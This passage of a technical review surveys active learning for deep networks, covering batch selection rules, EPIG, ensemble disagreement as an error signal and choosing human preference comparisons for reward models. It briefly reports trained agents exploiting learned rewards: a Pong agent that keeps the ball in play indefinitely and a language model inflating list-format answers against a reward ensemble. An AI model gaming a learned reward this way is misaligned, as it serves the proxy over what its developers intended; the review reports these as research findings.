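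Two automatic adjustments shift the rule from coverage towards uncertainty as labels accumulate. The first calibrates the model's probabilities. If a model is poor but well calibrated, its predictions are about equally uncertain for every image, so U(x) is nearly constant and the rule selects only for coverage. The second sets the radius of k to the smallest distance between any two labelled images. This distance shrinks as labels are added, until each labelled image covers little more than itself and the rule just picks uncertain images.

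The table shows average gains over random selection in percentage points. The networks for the two CIFAR datasets started from random weights, while the ImageNet networks used fixed pretrained features. MaxHerding is the same rule without the uncertainty term.

| Rule | CIFAR-10, low budget | CIFAR-10, high | CIFAR-100, low | CIFAR-100, high | ImageNet, low | ImageNet, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
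| Entropy | −1.8 | +2.2 | −1.7 | −0.6 | +1.7 | +1.2 |
| Margin | −0.4 | +2.5 | −0.3 | +1.1 | +1.8 | +0.9 |
| TypiClust | +3.7 | −0.8 | +3.3 | −0.1 | +4.9 | −9.9 |
| MaxHerding | +5.0 | +0.1 | +4.1 | −2.2 | +10.6 | −1.2 |
| Uncertainty Herding | +5.5 | +3.0 | +5.5 | +2.1 | +11.2 | +2.0 |

Pretrained features were enough for entropy and margin sampling to slightly beat random selection on ImageNet at low budgets. But MaxHerding, which ignores uncertainty, gained about nine points more than either. Most of the benefit at this stage therefore came from choosing examples that cover the pool, and also accounting for uncertainty added only 0.6 points.

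Bae and colleagues set the boundaries between low and high budgets by hand, partly according to which methods were winning, so the table makes the flip look cleaner than it would if they had fixed the boundaries in advance. They found that the choice between margin, entropy and confidence made little difference to their rule. All three scores come from a single network, so it remains unclear whether ensemble disagreement would improve the rule.

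SelectAL, a later proposal by Hacohen and Weinshall, instead uses the data to determine the right strategy, retraining the model many times to do so. But Bae and colleagues got very inconsistent results when they tried to reproduce SelectAL.

### Tuned classifiers and small batches

Some of these failures may come from poor training rather than selection. Hacohen and colleagues trained their supervised networks with the same initial learning rate at every budget, though the best rate for ten labels may be quite different from the best for 1,000. Lüth and colleagues tuned the classifier for each starting budget, which may be one reason BADGE rarely fell behind random selection in their experiments.

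Small batches should help too, because the model can correct a bad choice after a few labels instead of hundreds. Gal and colleagues' MNIST experiment, which succeeded with few labels, combined small batches with tuned regularisation and a starting set that included every digit.

Neither small batches nor strong regularisation is enough by itself. Zhao and colleagues acquired ten labels at a time, yet no popular selection rule reliably beat random selection on CIFAR-10 with fewer than 100 labels. Gupte and colleagues regularised their classifier strongly, and plain BALD still failed on Food101.

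Tuning also uses up labels. A practitioner with the 20 starting labels and 100 validation labels of that MNIST experiment could instead train on nearly all of them. If the problem had ten balanced classes, the training set would then be very unlikely to miss a class.

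## Choosing many questions at once

The original query by committee algorithm requests one label and updates the committee with it before choosing the next example. Most deep learning experiments instead request labels in batches, from 10 images on MNIST to 40,000 on ImageNet.

The main reason to choose examples in batches is to reduce retraining. When Mittal and colleagues went from 5,000 to 20,000 labels in batches of 2,500, they trained their five-network ensemble six times, for a total of 30 networks. Choosing one image at a time would have required training 75,000. Batches also save people's time. *BatchBALD* gives the example of commissioning a specialist to label one MRI scan, waiting for the model to retrain, and then commissioning a specialist again for the next scan.

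### Why the top scorers overlap

The simplest way to fill a batch is to score every example once and take those with the highest scores. This can waste labels, because each example is scored as if it were the only one in the batch.

Suppose four networks each predict with full confidence whether each of three photographs shows a truck, and photograph 2 is a near-copy of photograph 1.

| Network | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 (near-copy) | Photograph 3 |
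|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | no | no | yes |
| 4 | no | no | no |

Every photograph splits the networks evenly, so each has a BALD score of 1 bit. The scores of photographs 1 and 2 add up to 2 bits, but the networks give only two pairs of answers, yes-yes and no-no, so the two labels together provide just 1 bit. Two networks still match the labels, as they would after one label. For photographs 1 and 3, the networks give four equally likely pairs of answers, so the two labels provide 2 bits and only one network matches them.

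In a real pool, near-copies of a high-scoring image also score highly, so the top ten images may be nearly identical. Distinct images can be redundant too. Ten different trucks may all score highly for the same reason, and labelling one or two of them might make labelling the rest unnecessary.

In *Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning* (2021), Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues measured how quickly scores go out of date. They trained a network on 20 MNIST images, then added images one at a time by BALD score and compared each new ranking with the first. After about 50 additions, the images originally in the top 1% tended to rank low, because the network had learned from similar ones.

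They also tried making further choices with the old scores. With scores from the 20-label network, accuracy matched one-at-a-time selection for about 20 more labels and then fell behind. With scores from a network trained on 120 labels, the next 50 choices worked as well as choosing one at a time. This was a single run on an easy data set, but it suggests that large batches do the most harm when there are few labels.

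### Scoring the batch as a whole

Andreas Kirsch, Joost van Amersfoort and Yarin Gal designed BatchBALD to remove the double counting. It scores a batch of b examples by how much their labels y₁, …, y_b would jointly tell about the model's weights θ:

I(y₁, …, y_b ; θ) = H(y₁, …, y_b) − E[H(y₁, …, y_b | θ)],

where E averages over the members of the ensemble. For any one member, the predictions for different images are independent, so the last term is just a sum of separate entropies. The overlap shows up in the first term. For photographs 1 and 2 above, the joint entropy is 1 bit, although each has an entropy of 1 bit by itself.

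Checking every possible batch is hopeless, since a pool of 10,000 images contains nearly 3 × 10³³ different batches of ten. BatchBALD therefore builds the batch greedily:

1. Pick the image with the highest BALD score.
2. For every remaining image, compute the joint score of the batch so far plus that image.
3. Add the image that gives the highest joint score, and repeat step 2 until the batch is full.

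Each added image contributes less as the batch grows, because the images already chosen cover more of the information it could add. For scores with this property, greedy selection reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible joint score. (ProbCover's guarantee has the same form.) But the guarantee applies to the score that the current model computes and doesn't directly bound accuracy after retraining.

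The joint entropy takes a lot of computation because it depends on every possible combination of labels. With ten classes, a batch of five images has 100,000 combinations and a batch of ten has 10 billion. The program computes the entropy exactly for roughly the first four images, then estimates it from 10,000 sampled combinations. Sampling stops the computation from growing exponentially, but it adds noise to the scores in larger batches. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov, 2023) proposes an approximation that needs less computation for large batches.

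Small ensembles also limit the joint score. Labels can at most identify which member is right, so with five networks, the joint score of any batch is at most log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. Three well-chosen images can nearly reach that limit, after which the score barely distinguishes between the remaining candidates. Using 100 dropout passes raises the limit to 6.6 bits with less computation than a real ensemble would need, though the passes may all stay close to one solution.

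One experiment in *BatchBALD* used a pool with three slightly different copies of every MNIST image. With batches of ten, BALD did worse than random selection and the variation ratio only matched random selection, while BatchBALD still performed well. Adding more copies made BALD gradually worse.

The gain was smaller on ordinary MNIST. Over six runs with batches of ten, BatchBALD needed a median of 200 labels to reach 95% accuracy, and BALD needed 250. BatchBALD did almost as well as using BALD to choose one image at a time, and took far less computing time. BALD's performance fell substantially as the batch size grew from 1 to 40, while BatchBALD's fell only slightly.

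On EMNIST, a balanced collection of letters and digits in 47 classes, BALD could not beat random selection even with batches of five. BatchBALD beat both, partly because it spread its choices more evenly over the classes. These runs started with no labels, which probably contributed to BALD's failure, but BatchBALD succeeded from the same start. With a pretrained network on CINIC-10, which mixes images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, BatchBALD had a modest advantage over BALD, needing 1,170 labels instead of 1,330 to reach 59% accuracy.

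### Varied gradients

BADGE, which did well in the comparisons by Lüth and colleagues, is designed to choose varied questions without computing joint probabilities. *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds* (Ash, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes its three steps, which need only one network.

1. Give every unlabelled image a provisional label, the class that the network considers most likely.
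2. Compute how training on that label would change the weights in the network's last layer. The result is a gradient vector, whose length shows the size of the change and whose direction shows which weights would move.
3. Pick one image at random. Then pick each further image with a probability proportional to the squared distance between its vector and the nearest vector already chosen.

The length of the vector measures uncertainty. If two images have equally strong features in a two-class task, a 50–50 prediction gives a vector 50 times as long as a 99–1 prediction. The provisional label may be wrong, but any other label would produce a vector at least as long, so the method never overestimates the size of the change.

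The distances keep the batch varied because near-copies have nearly identical vectors, so once BADGE has chosen one, it is very unlikely to choose another. Images that the network classifies with high confidence all have vectors close to zero, so they rarely enter the batch either. But BADGE does not measure disagreement, and an image that is ambiguous even to people can still have a long vector.

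Ash and colleagues compared BADGE with random selection and five other rules in 33 settings, using seven data sets, three kinds of network and batches of 100, 1,000 or 10,000. They ran each setting five times, starting with 100 labels each time. BADGE had the best overall record. But margin sampling, which simply takes the top scorers, did equally well with batches of 100 and 1,000 and fell behind only at 10,000. Redundancy apparently didn't do much harm on these data sets until batches became huge.

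They used no data augmentation, so the later results of Lüth and colleagues, with tuned networks, are better evidence that BADGE is reliable.

### Adding noise to the scores

Kirsch and colleagues propose a much simpler remedy. Since today's scores are only a rough guide to which images will be useful after a few more labels, they add random noise to the scores before taking the highest. In the version they recommend for BALD, called PowerBALD, this amounts to drawing images without replacement with probability proportional to

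score^β.

At β = 1, the default, an image with a score of 0.6 bits is six times as likely to be drawn next as one with 0.1 bits. Lower values of β make the selection closer to random, and higher values make it closer to taking the top scorers.

This rule works because it spreads the batch over many more images, so near-copies rarely end up in it together. It doesn't check whether two chosen images are alike, so if one scene filled half the pool, it would still choose that scene far too often.

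The method takes almost no extra computation. The table shows the seconds needed to choose a batch from 10,000 images in ten classes, not counting training.

| Batch size | Top scorers | Scores with noise | BADGE | BatchBALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 9 | 566 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 82 | 5,364 |
| 500 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 409 | 29,984 |

BADGE takes less than a second per chosen image, which is trivial compared with a specialist's time. BatchBALD takes about a minute, and longer for larger pools. With the 311,000 training images in MIO-TCD, BatchBALD would take roughly half an hour per chosen image.

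On MNIST with four copies of each image, adding noise to the BALD scores clearly beat taking the top scores. It nearly matched BatchBALD with the default β and beat it when Kirsch and colleagues tuned β, which practitioners usually cannot do. It also beat BADGE. However, these comparisons used batches of 5 for BatchBALD, 10 for the noisy scores and 20 for BADGE, which had done better with larger batches.

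The MIO-TCD traffic images are a more realistic test because they include duplicates and rare classes. With batches of 100, PowerBALD and BADGE performed almost identically. Both were much better than random selection but only slightly better than picking the images with the highest BALD scores. Picking by highest score must therefore also have beaten random selection comfortably, and improving the batch added only a little. This comparison used three runs per method.

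The experiment with the most repetitions estimated how much a treatment programme affected infants' health. Across 400 runs with batches of ten, PowerBALD's estimates were significantly better than those from either top-scoring or random selection.

Noise can also compensate for a bad score. On a dataset of characters partly hidden by random shapes, selecting by entropy alone favoured unreadable images. Adding noise fixed most of the problem, though BADGE still did better. Some of the benefit of noise may come from relying less on a flawed score rather than from avoiding redundancy.

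### When does batch size matter?

Lüth and colleagues tested the effect of batch size directly, using pretrained networks and few labels. On CIFAR-100 they started with 500 labels and tried batches of 50, 500 and 2,000. The table shows accuracy in per cent at 1,500 labels, averaged over three runs.

| Rule | Batches of 50 | Batches of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.9 | 49.8 |
| BALD | 49.4 | 46.0 |
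| BADGE | 50.0 | 50.2 |
| Core-set | 49.3 | 49.7 |
| Entropy | 47.1 | 46.8 |

Smaller batches raised BALD by 3.4 points, from well below random selection to about level with it. The other rules' results hardly changed. BADGE already builds varied batches, so it had little to gain. Entropy stayed almost three points below random selection even with batches of 50, so its problem must be mainly which images it ranks highest rather than the batch size.

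Later, at 4,500 labels, BALD was less accurate than random selection even with the smaller batches. Its accuracy was 55.9% with batches of 500 and 52.1% with batches of 2,000, while random selection reached about 60%. Even in its best case, BALD took 20 rounds of selection instead of two to match random selection, which needs none, so a practitioner had no reason to use it.

On the ISIC-2019 skin lesion dataset, BALD's apparent improvement with smaller batches could easily be chance. BALD was between one and two points better with batches of 10 than with batches of 40, but the accuracy of random selection, which should not depend on batch size, differed by 2.8 points between the same two settings at 240 labels.

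Several earlier studies found that batch size made little difference. Lüth et al. attribute this to those studies' large starting sets of labels. Munjal et al. started with 5,000 labels and compared only two batch sizes, both large (2,500 and 5,000). Beck et al. and Zhan et al. started with 1,000 labels, and Atighehchian et al. started with 500 labels and a pretrained network.

The contrast is sharper in labels per class. All of these studies started with at least 50, while the CIFAR-100 test started with five. This fits the MNIST experiment with old scores, where the ranking became much more stable between 20 and 120 labels.

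The explanation is plausible but incomplete. At the largest MIO-TCD budget, BALD did worse than random selection with pretrained networks but better with networks trained from scratch, although both used the same batch size and the same size of starting set. Something about the pretrained networks' uncertainty must also matter.

Other work mostly supports smaller batches. *nnActive* (2025) halved and doubled the batch size on 3D medical scans while keeping the total number of labels fixed. Smaller batches generally helped, and helped rules that take the top-scoring examples more than rules that add noise, as expected if redundancy is the problem. In some cases, active learning beat random selection only with smaller batches.

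Both small and large batches can work well. In *Diversity-Aware Batch-Mode Active Learning for Efficient Sampling in Data-Driven Constitutive Modeling* (2026), which uses a committee to choose simulations of how materials deform, batches of two to four did almost as well as single queries. *Training Data Distribution Search with Ensemble Active Learning* (Chitta, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) used four networks to choose about half a million ImageNet images at once, doubling the training set from 40% to 80% of the collection. Choosing the images with the highest variation ratios gave 72.8% accuracy, against 71.7% for random selection. But selecting that much of a pool mostly means leaving out the images on which the networks agree, so redundancy among the chosen images matters much less.

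Large batches may also reduce the benefit of using an ensemble. *GATTA* (2026) improves a model's uncertainty estimates on graph data, where examples are linked to each other. Its advantage over ordinary estimates shrank as batches grew from 1 to 100, because a large batch includes so many of the top-ranked examples that their exact order matters less. If the same holds for ensembles, five networks help most when batches are small, which is also when retraining them takes the most compute.

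### How much of the gap comes from batching?

In theory, asking one well-chosen question at a time can make the error fall exponentially. If batching were the main reason deep active learning falls short of this, choosing questions one at a time should restore most of the gain.

In their 2023 benchmark, Werner and colleagues added one label at a time, and the gains were still small. Averaged over seven real data sets, margin sampling's accuracy over the whole run was 4% higher than random selection's and BADGE's was 2% higher, while BALD's was 2% lower. These are relative differences, not percentage points. On one of the data sets, Werner and colleagues also compared BALD and BADGE with batched versions, which at best matched the single-question versions.

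They also built an "oracle" that uses information unavailable in practice. At each step, it tries a sample of candidates with their true labels and keeps the one that most improves accuracy on the test set. Its average accuracy was only 12% above random selection's. The oracle looks just one step ahead, so a better sequence of questions may exist, and TypiClust did beat it on one data set. Still, the result suggests that these tasks left little room for the exponential gains predicted by theory, however small the batches, though tasks with very rare classes may leave more.

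Ensembles can beat random selection even with large batches, as the DenseNet ensemble of Beluch and colleagues clearly did on CIFAR-10 with batches of 2,000. Batching therefore probably explains many of the failures on pools full of near-copies and some of the failures with few labels, but only a small part of the gap between the theory and results on ordinary image and text tasks. Using BADGE or adding a little noise can recover much of the gain lost to batching, but neither helps when the underlying score is highest for the wrong examples.

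## Whether disagreement marks the questions worth asking

Choosing examples by disagreement assumes that a label improves an ensemble most where its members' predictions differ. This assumption can fail if no label would resolve the disagreement, or if resolving it would not improve the predictions that matter. It can also fail if the members are so similar that they agree even where they are wrong.

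### Questions that a model cannot learn

In visual question answering, a model answers questions about a photograph, such as "What is on the shelf?" *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested whether active learning reduces the number of labelled questions such a model needs. It compared random selection with least-confidence sampling, entropy (with and without dropout), BALD and three versions of core-set. The five models ranged from logistic regression to LXMERT, a transformer pretrained on images paired with text. Two of the four data sets had pools of 400,000 and 900,000 questions. The other two had 4,000 to 5,000 questions about food or sport, with only 20 possible answers each.

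No rule reliably beat random selection, and some did worse. Changing the starting set from 5% to 50% of the pool did not change this, so a cold start cannot be the whole explanation. The rules also failed on the small data sets, so a huge number of possible answers was not the cause. But each round added 10% of the pool, which on the largest data set meant choosing 90,000 questions from one set of scores. Redundant batches may therefore have hurt BALD in particular.

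To find the cause, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on the whole pool and recorded the probability it assigned to the correct answer on each pass through the data. For 25–30% of the questions in VQA-2, the 400,000-question data set, this probability was low and hardly changed. The model never learned to answer these questions, even though their answers were in its training set. The active rules selected many of them in the early rounds and selected easier questions only as the hard ones ran out. Random selection took easy and hard questions in proportion to their numbers.

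Karamcheti and colleagues then read 100 of the hardest questions from each of the two large data sets. In VQA-2, all 100 required the model either to read text in the picture or to know something the picture did not show. In the other data set, the questions were either underspecified (such as asking what is on a shelf that holds several things) or needed several steps of reasoning. They call such groups collective outliers, because the1 group differs from the rest of the data even if no single question looks odd.

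BALD should give an underspecified question a low score if each ensemble member's prediction is uncertain, but it gives a high score if the members make different confident predictions. More labels may not lower that high score, because a network that cannot read text will probably keep guessing however many labelled street signs it trains on.

As a test, Karamcheti and colleagues removed the questions on which the model's confidence and variability were both low, using the product of the two as a score. When they removed half the pool, active learning was up to two or three times as label-efficient as random selection. The advantage was smaller when they removed 25%, and smaller again at 10%. This is good evidence that the outliers caused much of the failure. But the questions the model never learned made up only 25–30% of the pool, so removing half must also have removed many learnable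 ones, which may account for part of the gain.

A practitioner cannot use this remedy, because finding the outliers required labels for the entire pool. Which questions are outliers also depends on the model. A model that can read text could learn from the questions about street signs, though "What is on the shelf?" would still have several right answers.

### Information that does not help with the task

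BALD measures how much information a label is expected to provide about a model's weights, but a practitioner usually wants good predictions on a particular kind of input. Suppose four networks each predict with full confidence whether an image shows a truck. The pool contains a blurred street photograph and a scanned receipt, and the finished model must classify ordinary street photographs.

| Network | Blurred photograph | Scanned receipt | Ordinary photograph |
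|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | no |
| 4 | no | no | no |

The blurred photograph and the receipt both split the networks evenly, so each has a BALD score of 1 bit. Labeling either one eliminates two networks. The remaining two agree about the ordinary photograph if the label was for the blurred photograph, but still disagree if it was for the receipt, so labeling the receipt does not help with this task.

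Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, propose a score that captures this difference, the expected predictive information gain (EPIG). Let x be a candidate with unknown label y, and let x′ be a random input of the kind the model will face, with label y′. Then

EPIG(x) = E[H(y′ | x′) − H(y′ | x′, x, y)],

where E averages over the inputs x′ and over the labels y that the model expects. The score is the expected drop in uncertainty about y′ from learning y. In the example, it is 1 bit for the blurred photograph and 0 for the receipt.

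Computing EPIG does not require retraining the model for every possible label. For each pair of inputs, the program multiplies each member's probabilities for y and y′ and averages the products over the members to get a joint probability p̄(y, y′). The information that one label gives about the other is

Σ p̄(y, y′) log₂ [p̄(y, y′) / (p̄(y) p̄(y′))],

summed over all pairs of labels. EPIG is the average of this quantity over a sample of target inputs. With 100 target inputs, it takes roughly 100 times as much computation as BALD, not counting the members' predictions.

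*Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021), an earlier paper on EPIG, traces the idea to a score that MacKay introduced in 1992.

Bickford Smith and colleagues also show that labels can give a lot of information about a model but almost none about the predictions it has to make. In their example, a model learns a curve along the whole number line but only has to predict it between 0 and 1. The algorithm requests labels at M, 2M, 3M and so on up to M². For large M, each label gives about half a bit of information about the curve, so the total BALD score grows without limit as M increases, while the information about the curve between 0 and 1 shrinks to zero. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves more generally that a label can be as informative as possible about the unknown state of the world and still be useless for a given prediction.

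This problem gets worse with larger pools, which contain more unusual inputs. In a simulated task with two-dimensional inputs, Bickford Smith and colleagues compared BALD, EPIG and random selection over 100 runs of up to 50 labels each. With a pool of 100,000 inputs, BALD did far worse than random selection because it kept choosing points at the extremes, while EPIG did well. The pool and the test data came from the same distribution, so a mismatch between them did not cause BALD's poor results.

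They also tested three versions of MNIST, with up to 300 labels and 20 runs per method. The first was balanced. In the second, five of the digits were ten times as common in the pool as the other five, but all ten were equally common in the test set. In the third, the model only had to tell 1s from 7s, and the labeller marked the other eight digits in the pool "neither". EPIG beat BALD, random selection, entropy and BADGE on all three versions, and its lead over BALD was largest on the third. It still did well when its target inputs came from the pool, which matters because practitioners often have no separate sample of the inputs the model will face.

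On three small data sets of telescope readings, satellite images and speech, EPIG matched or beat BALD with both a dropout network and a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees). These results are good evidence for choosing EPIG over BALD, but none of the experiments used separately trained neural networks, and MNIST is an easy data set.

EPIG may not solve the problem of collective outliers. If a quarter of the questions the model will face require reading text, EPIG scores labels for those questions as relevant. It also estimates a label's value from the ensemble members' predictions, so it can overrate labels that the network can't learn from.

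### Members fine-tuned from one language model

Developers often train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model learns to produce responses that score highly. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, calculate that 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each would take one person more than four years. They tested whether an ensemble could reduce this work by choosing which pairs people compare.

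They made each member of the ensemble by copying the same pretrained language model of 417 million parameters, replacing its last layer with one with random weights, and fine-tuning the whole network on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. To make the members differ more, they randomly gave each comparison a weight of 0 or 2 for each member, so every member trained on about half the data.

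The algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random from the 92,858 in the training set, requested the human label for the one with the highest score, and repeated this until it had 4,096 labels. Gleave and Irving tried three scores:

- Uncertainty sampling chose the comparison whose predicted probability was closest to 50%.
- The variance rule chose the comparison on which the members' probabilities varied most.
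- Thompson sampling picked one member at random and chose the option to which that member gave the highest reward.

None of them significantly beat random selection over five training seeds. The result was the same with 1,024 labels and when the models were tested on summaries of news articles instead of Reddit posts.

Uncertainty sampling may have failed because people disagree much more about some pairs of summaries than about others, so the comparisons closest to 50% may have had the noisiest labels. The variance rule should avoid this problem, but it did no better.

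The test may not have been sensitive enough to detect a modest gain. Even after training on the full data set, the 417M model agreed with the human labels only 61.8% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Any benefit from better selection had to show up within that gap of about 12 percentage points.

Gleave and Irving also warn that choosing from a fixed pool may understate the benefit of active learning, because an algorithm that could generate new pairs of summaries might find more informative comparisons. Young gives an extreme example of a pool without useful questions. Every label in the pool is a coin flip, but the label the model must predict depends on a hidden fact that shows up only in another kind of input. A single label for that kind of input would remove the uncertainty, which no number of labels from the pool would reduce.

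They tested only one task, and random selection may be hard to beat there if most comparisons are about equally informative.

### How closely disagreement tracks error

To test whether the uncertainty estimates were at fault, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with labels drawn at random from the probabilities of an "oracle", a reward model trained on the full data set. They treated these probabilities as the truth, so they knew exactly how noisy each label was. They then trained ensembles on some of the data and measured, for each comparison, how far the ensemble's prediction was from the oracle's and how much the ensemble's members disagreed.

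The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42 members. (A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the comparisons by disagreement gave the same order as ranking them by error, and 0 would mean that the two rankings were unrelated.) Larger models had slightly higher correlations. Training each member on a different random half of the data may have helped a little, but the difference was not statistically significant.

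If disagreement and error follow a bivariate normal distribution after suitable rescaling, 0.36 means roughly that the comparison with more disagreement in a random pair also has the larger error about 62% of the time. The most disputed of 16 random comparisons would on average be at about the 68th percentile of error, compared with the 50th for random selection and the 94th for a perfect score. Even the best ensemble would therefore have moved the choice only about two-fifths of the way from random to perfect.

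Gleave and Irving conclude that poor uncertainty estimates largely explain the failure of active learning. This is plausible, but they never tested whether a more accurate estimate would have reduced the number of labels needed. A more accurate estimate might not help, because the examples a model gets most wrong are not always useful to label. Among the visual questions that Karamcheti and colleagues studied, a score that tracked error perfectly would have selected the unlearnable ones first.

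Disagreement has tracked error more closely in other ensembles. In *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), an ensemble classified photographs of birds, and the rank correlation between its disagreement and whether its answer was correct was about −0.46 to −0.48. The correlation is negative because answers were less often correct when disagreement was higher. These figures are not directly comparable with 0.36, since whether an answer is right or wrong is a coarser measure than the size of an error.

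*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that different language models disagreed more on wrong answers than on right ones, even when uncertainty scores that did not compare models were low.

Young's theorems give a further reason for caution. If training leads every member to the same prediction, disagreement falls to zero even when real uncertainty remains. If the members instead fit the training data exactly and differ elsewhere, the variance of their predictions in the case Young analyses is

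α² ‖P_N x‖²,

where α is the scale of the random starting weights and P_N x is the part of the input x that the training data leave unconstrained. Doubling α therefore quadruples the apparent uncertainty without any change in what the members know. For active learning this matters less than it seems, because α multiplies every score equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. It matters more for anyone who wants to ask a human whenever disagreement exceeds a fixed threshold.

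### Making fine-tuned ensembles more diverse

Gleave and Irving suspected that their ensemble members were too alike because all of them came from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because the network stays close to its pretrained weights, but this also limits how much the members can differ. Their explanation fits Beluch and colleagues' finding that shared starting weights make ensemble selection worse. *Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model* (2022) describes the same problem in text classifiers and notes that adding enough noise to the weights to make the members differ also makes them less accurate.

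Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) tested the explanation by pretraining five language models with different random seeds at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model five times as a reward model, so they could compare ensembles whose members differed in pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. All the reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time.

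The separately pretrained ensembles also picked better summaries. Eisenstein and colleagues had reward models pick the best of many candidates for the Reddit summaries, and a larger reward model then compared each pick with an ordinary output. The pick won 90% of the time with a separately pretrained ensemble, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared its pretraining and 85.3% with a single reward model. This supports Gleave and Irving's explanation only indirectly, because the experiment did not use disagreement to choose comparisons for labelling.

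Even separate pretraining did not remove shared mistakes. When a language model was trained against one of these ensembles to be a helpful assistant, the share of its answers in list format rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the human preference data. Three of the five members produced the same increase in lists when used alone, so disagreement between members would be a poor way to detect it.

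Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much diversity shared training removes. They trained small language models part of the way, then made copies and continued training each copy on the same remaining data in a different order. If the copies separate after b of T units of training, the share of disagreement lost, compared with fully independent models, is approximately

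0.857 (b/T)^0.445.

Copies that separate halfway through training lose about 63% of the disagreement, and copies that separate with 10% of training left lose about 82%. The formula cannot hold all the way to the end of training, because it predicts that 14% of the disagreement remains at b = T, when the copies are identical. It is therefore a poor guide to reward models that share all their training except fine-tuning on a few thousand comparisons. The experiments also measured disagreement about the next piece of text, not about human preferences.

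Many recent ensembles share even more. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains only small matrices added to them, so each new member takes little memory. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that pairs of LoRA models disagreed a quarter to half as much as pairs that updated all their weights from the same point, 62.5% of the way through training. Their formula implies that pairs that update all their weights from that point keep about 30% of the disagreement, so the LoRA pairs would keep only 8–15%.

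Researchers have found several ways to recover some of this diversity. In *POETS* (2026), which uses an ensemble to optimise a language model's outputs, increasing the rank of the LoRA matrices from 16 to 256 made the members more diverse. Giving each member its own random weighting of the data also helped, and the effect was clearer than in Gleave and Irving's experiment. In *ST-LoRA* (2026), which labels regions of agricultural images, LoRA members were at first less diverse than fully trained ones. Data augmentation made both kinds more diverse, and on one measure the LoRA members then disagreed more than the fully trained ones.

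More disagreement is not always better. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues added a training penalty that pushed the ensemble members' predictions apart. The members disagreed more at every model size, but each became less accurate, which largely cancelled the benefit of combining them. If members disagree because some of them have become worse, their disagreement is a poor guide to which labels would help.

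*RewardUQ* (2026) compared four ways of estimating uncertainty in reward models built on Qwen3, a family of open language models. The methods were ensembles of small networks on top of shared features, LoRA ensembles, dropout, and a single linear layer with a Bayesian estimate of its uncertainty. The Bayesian layer, which needs no ensemble, did best in most settings but not all. The choice and size of the starting model mattered more than the method. Methods that kept the language model's features fixed did much better when the model had already been trained on millions of preference comparisons, but a project that needs active learning to save labels may have no such model for its task. The study measured accuracy and calibration, but not how many labels the methods would save.

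Larger models may also disagree less. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, found that measured epistemic uncertainty collapses as networks grow, possibly because a large network already acts like an average of many smaller ones. Splitting a large network into varied sub-networks recovered some of the lost uncertainty.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found a gentler decline in their language models, where disagreement fell by roughly 17–37% for every tenfold increase in size. The members' shared avoidable error fell faster, so disagreement accounted for a growing but still small part of the total. They estimate, by extrapolation, that disagreement between models with a trillion parameters would reveal only about 13–33% of their avoidable error, even if the models were trained independently.

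## Choosing human preference data for language models

Before developers routinely trained language models on human preferences, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017) used ensemble disagreement to choose which pairs of video clips to ask people to compare. The clips were one or two seconds long. They trained simulated robots and Atari game players with a reward model learned from these comparisons.

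The reward model gives each clip a score r. The probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is then

σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Two clips with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a clip that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Most later work on language models uses the same formula, the Bradley–Terry model.

Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different random resamples of the comparisons. They drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and showed people the pairs on which the three models' predicted probabilities varied most.

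Christiano and colleagues compared choosing pairs by disagreement among three reward models with choosing them at random. They kept all three models in both cases, so any difference had to come from the selection. They averaged five runs on the robot tasks, with 700 comparisons each, and three runs on the Atari games, with 5,500 each. On some tasks, choosing by disagreement made the results worse. Human error cannot explain this, because the labels came from each task's true reward function. But a variance computed from three models is a very noisy signal, and Christiano and colleagues call it a crude approximation. They would have preferred to estimate how much each answer would help the robot or player.

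The timing of the comparisons also mattered. When they all came from the beginning of training, the reward model learned only part of the task. One Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it kept the ball in play indefinitely.

Better selection would not have saved much money in training an Atari player. Training took about $25 of computing and 5,000 comparisons. The comparisons took roughly five hours, or $36 of work at the US minimum wage, so halving their number would have saved $18. The case for selection is stronger for language models, where a single comparison can take minutes and may need an expert.

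### A fixed pool of human comparisons

The simplest way to study selection for language models is to hide the labels of an existing set of comparisons, as in most image experiments. Gleave and Irving did this with summaries of Reddit posts, and their ensemble did no better than random selection. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, repeated the test on the same 92,858 comparisons with a much larger language model (7 billion parameters). They kept the model fixed and trained an ensemble of small networks on top of it.

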